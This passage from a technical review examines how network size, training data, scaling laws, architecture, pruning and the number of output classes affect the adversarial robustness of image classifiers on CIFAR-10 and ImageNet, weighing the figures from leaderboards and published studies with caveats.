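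| ImageNet, 4/255 | the same, with MeanSparse | about 200 million | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | best non-robust network | varies | 91.0% | not reported |

The parameter count given for the WideResNet-94-16 is extrapolated from shallower networks of the same width, which have 267 million parameters at 70 layers and 316 million at 82.

MeanSparse modifies a network after training. It replaces feature values that are close to the feature's mean with the mean itself, which removes small variations that an adversary could exploit. This resembles the rounding in Nakkiran's Construction 1 and the thresholds in Allen-Zhu and Li's networks. The weights, the training data and nearly all of the computation stay the same, so MeanSparse is one of the cleanest available tests of a change in the function class.

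The result of that test is uncertain. SPIN-UMass' *MeanSparse* reports that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, and Bunzel's benchmark uses the higher figure. But Croce and colleagues' leaderboard lists the modified network at 73.10%, below the original. For a second network, SPIN-UMass reports a rise from 71.07% to 72.78%, while the leaderboard lists 68.94%. A stronger attack would explain both differences, in which case the modification made neither network more robust.

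The accuracy gap in the table is also larger than the loss due to robustness. The 91.0% on ImageNet comes from CoCa, a model pretrained on a huge collection of images and captions, so the compared models differ in data and architecture as well as training objective. Bunzel therefore also compares robust networks with ordinarily trained ones of the same architecture. The robust networks were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

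Even this comparison is imperfect, because about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 entries at this radius used extra training data, which should reduce the difference, and the ordinary accuracies come from separate projects with their own training methods. The comparison also includes many older networks. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% standard accuracy, against 87.49% for all 98 entries.

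Combining networks can recover some of the lost standard accuracy. MixedNUTS (2024) mixes the outputs of a robust WideResNet-70-16 and a non-robust ResNet-152 without further training. It has 95.19% standard and 69.71% robust accuracy, compared with 93.25% and 70.69% for a 2023 WideResNet-70-16 alone. The combination belongs to a larger hypothesis class than either of its networks, but it improves on the 2023 network only in standard accuracy.

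### Larger networks with and without more data

Dividing robust accuracy by standard accuracy gives the share of correct predictions that remain correct under attack. The table shows this share for networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. The first two groups come from Mądry and colleagues and from *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, and the others are leaderboard entries by Gowal and colleagues. The attacks differ between groups, so only networks within the same group are comparable.

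| Training | Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct predictions that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 2017 | narrow ResNet | 79.4% | 43.7% | 55% |
| | wide ResNet | 87.3% | 45.8% | 52% |
| Adversarial, 2020 | ResNet-18 | 76.6% | 43.2% | 56% |
| | ResNet-50 | 80.7% | 43.9% | 54% |
| Gowal, 2020, no additional data | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.6% | 56.8% | 66% |
| | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.3% | 57.1% | 67% |
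| Gowal, 2021, 100 million generated images | ResNet-18 | 87.4% | 58.5% | 67% |
| | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% | 63.4% | 72% |
| | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.7% | 66.1% | 74% |

In the first two groups, the larger network is slightly more robust only because it is more accurate. A smaller share of its correct predictions survive an attack. Someone who looked only at robust accuracy might wrongly conclude that size makes these networks more stable. This decline disappears with Gowal's training method, and with 100 million generated images the larger networks are clearly more stable. Size seems to help most when there is enough training data.

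Gowal's 2020 entries also separate the effect of data from that of size. Adding images to the training data of a WideResNet-70-16, which leaves the hypothesis class unchanged, raised robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9%. Replacing a WideResNet-28-10 with a WideResNet-70-16, which has about seven times as many parameters, raised it from 62.8% to 65.9% when both were trained with additional images. This replacement changes both the class and the computation.

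Better training has also raised the robust accuracy of smaller networks far above what larger ones once achieved. Mądry's WideResNet-34-10 has 44.04% robust accuracy on the leaderboard, while a WideResNet-28-10, which is shallower and has fewer parameters, now reaches 67.73%. The smaller class therefore already contained a much more robust classifier, but researchers needed more data and better training methods to find it. The best WideResNet-94-16 scores another 6 points higher, but it has about ten times as many parameters and was also trained differently.

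### Scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues varied network size, dataset size and image quality systematically, whereas leaderboard entries usually differ in several ways at once. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The images came from three generators at various settings, which gave seven levels of quality. With few exceptions, a network saw each image only once. The attack and the general training method stayed the same, but the learning rate and batch size changed with the dataset.

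For synthetic images as good as real ones, they fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. With poorer images, B and E are larger. The terms roughly correspond to a class that is too small, too little data, and an error that neither can remove. The loss is that of TRADES, which combines errors on unaltered and attacked images, so the formula does not describe robust error alone.

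According to the fit, the best network size for a given amount of computation C grows as C^0.48 and the best dataset size as C^0.52. With 100 times the computation, the best network has about 9 times as many parameters and the best dataset about 11 times as many images. Language models trained without an adversary follow nearly the same rule, so robust training does not seem to favour size over data.

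The previous record holder, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters on more images. It reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. The two networks differed in both size and training data, but the result shows that the smaller network can represent a classifier at least as robust as the larger one.

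Size and data can also substitute for each other to some extent. The fitted law predicts that a network half the optimal size reaches the same loss with only about 10% more computation, if it trains on more images. We would not expect this if these networks were just below a sharp capacity threshold, like the small MNIST networks that collapsed.

### A predicted ceiling at 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available at the time. Extrapolating from their best network with their scaling exponents gives about 6 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training images. These figures extrapolate across almost nine orders of magnitude, so they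 illustrate how slowly scaling would improve robustness rather than predict a particular network.

The ceiling depends partly on the choice of formula. Two of the three fits include a constant E, which forces the loss to level off. For images from one of the best generators, these fits put the lowest possible loss at 0.55 or 0.56. The third fit, a power law without a constant, predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations for the same images, which is below that limit. The training runs behind the data were much smaller, too small to determine which formula is right. Even if the limit is real, it applies to WideResNets with this training method, and another architecture could have a different one.

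Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether the ceiling comes from the images themselves by having three members of the research team label the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. The three labelled about 64% correctly on average, and did much better on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 labelled 44% of the 2,629 images correctly, which gives 85.31% by the same calculation.

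Bartoldson and colleagues classified 727 of the attacked images as invalid because too few labellers could still confidently identify the original class. In 39% of these, most labellers made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for humans to 96.46%.

The agreement between the human result and the predicted ceiling is weaker evidence than it appears. The attack targeted the network, so the human result measures how well people recognise adversarial examples designed to fool a network. An attack designed to fool people might cause them to make more errors. The study also had only three participants, all of them on the research team.

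The invalid images nevertheless weaken the argument that human vision proves a robust classifier exists for CIFAR-10. They also limit what we can conclude from the separation that Yang and colleagues measured. A change within the attack radius can make an image look like another class to people, even though no training image of that class is nearby. A classifier could still give the changed image its original label, but it would then disagree with human judgement.

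### Architecture at a similar size

If network size matters less than it once seemed to, how a given number of parameters is arranged might matter more. Depth has a small effect in the largest networks. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 and a WideResNet-106-16 with generated images in 2021. Croce and colleagues report robust accuracies of 64.20% and 64.58%, a difference of 38 test images, although the deeper network has about 50% more parameters. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), greater depth and greater width both improved certified accuracy on MNIST, but the widest network did slightly worse than one half as wide.

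Peng and colleagues redesigned the WideResNet architecture in 2023. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, this raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.69% to 71.07%, a difference of 38 of the 10,000 test images. Earlier redesigns are harder to judge because they came with their own training methods. Huang and colleagues' WideResNet-34-R from 2021 has 91.23% standard and 62.54% robust accuracy, but an ordinary WideResNet-34-10 from the same year, trained with a different method, has slightly higher accuracy on both measures, at 91.47% and 62.83%.

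Comparisons of activation functions have the same problem. Smooth alternatives to ReLU, such as SiLU, might give the attack more useful gradients during training. A WideResNet-28-10 with an adjustable version of SiLU reached 61.55% robust accuracy in 2021, compared with 60.73% for one of Rebuffi's networks with the same depth and width. These networks come from different projects, so the activation function may not be the cause of the difference. Bartoldson and colleagues used SiLU in all their networks, so their experiments cannot show how much it helps either.

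On ImageNet, one research group trained both a transformer and a convolutional network of about the same size, which makes for a better comparison. A transformer combines information from different parts of an image with weights that depend on the image, while a convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere. SPIN-UMass gives these accuracies for the two networks before and after the MeanSparse modification:

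| Network | Type | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | transformer | 78.9% | 59.6% | 62.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 78.0% | 58.5% | 59.6% |

Without the modification, the transformer is about one percentage point better on both measures, which is too small a difference to show that robustness requires a transformer. Larger transformers were not much more robust on CIFAR-10 either. Debenedetti and colleagues trained small, medium and large versions of XCiT in 2022, which had robust accuracies of 56.1%, 57.3% and 57.6%. WideResNets trained with generated images did better, but they used a different training method and more data.

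Parameter count predicts robustness even less well across very different architectures. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested networks that label every pixel of an image. E-Net takes up 1.5 megabytes and Dilated-Net 512.6 megabytes, yet attacks affected them similarly. The most robust network was neither the largest nor the most accurate. Because the networks differ in their whole design, the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, but it shows that a network more than 300 times larger need not be more robust.

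### Removing weights after training

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. The pruned networks form a subset of the original class, so if one of them is robust, the smaller class is sufficient for robustness. Croce and colleagues list a pruned WideResNet-28-10 from *HYDRA* (2020) with 88.98% standard and 57.14% robust accuracy. An unpruned WideResNet-28-10 from 2019, also trained with additional images, has 89.69% and 59.53%. Pruning thus appears to have lowered accuracy only slightly, although differences in training could have made the drop look smaller or larger than it was.

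If a researcher can prune a robust network but cannot train an equally robust one of the smaller size from scratch, the large network was needed to find the classifier rather than to represent it. That would favour Nakkiran's hypothesis (B), about computation, over hypothesis (C), about the complexity of the classifier. A proper test would be to train the pruned design from scratch with the same data and the same amount of computation. The two leaderboard entries do not include that test.

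### Fewer output classes

*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* varies the training labels but not the body of the network. The task at test time is always to tell one CIFAR-10 class from the other nine. Some networks train with only these two labels, while others train with up to all ten original classes. For a fair comparison, an attack counts as successful only if it moves an image across the boundary between the chosen class and the rest. The experiment used 20 random orderings of the classes and a ResNet-18.

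After ordinary training, networks that had seen more labels were slightly more accurate on the two-way task. After adversarial training, going from ten labels to six made little difference, but networks with four or two labels were much more robust. The training images and the architecture, apart from the output layer, were the same in every case, so the difference comes mainly from what the network has to learn, not from its capacity. One possible reason is that adversarial training on ten classes has to push many boundaries away from the data at once, although only one matters for the two-way task.

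The next experiment in the same work combined ten trained two-way networks into a classifier that chose the class whose network gave the highest score. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, this raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 under a 20-step attack from 43.2% to 44.4%, and its standard accuracy from 76.6% to 80.5%. For a small convolutional network under Euclidean attacks of radius 0.5, robust accuracy rose from 47.4% to 55.4%.

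The combined classifier uses ten networks instead of one, so it has about ten times the parameters and takes about ten times the computation to train. Its advantage could come from the simpler tasks, the larger hypothesis class or the additional training. Training a single network with the same total parameters and computation would help separate these explanations. The ten networks' gradients also point in different directions, which makes it harder for a gradient-based attack to fool them together. Part of the measured gain might therefore disappear under a stronger attack.
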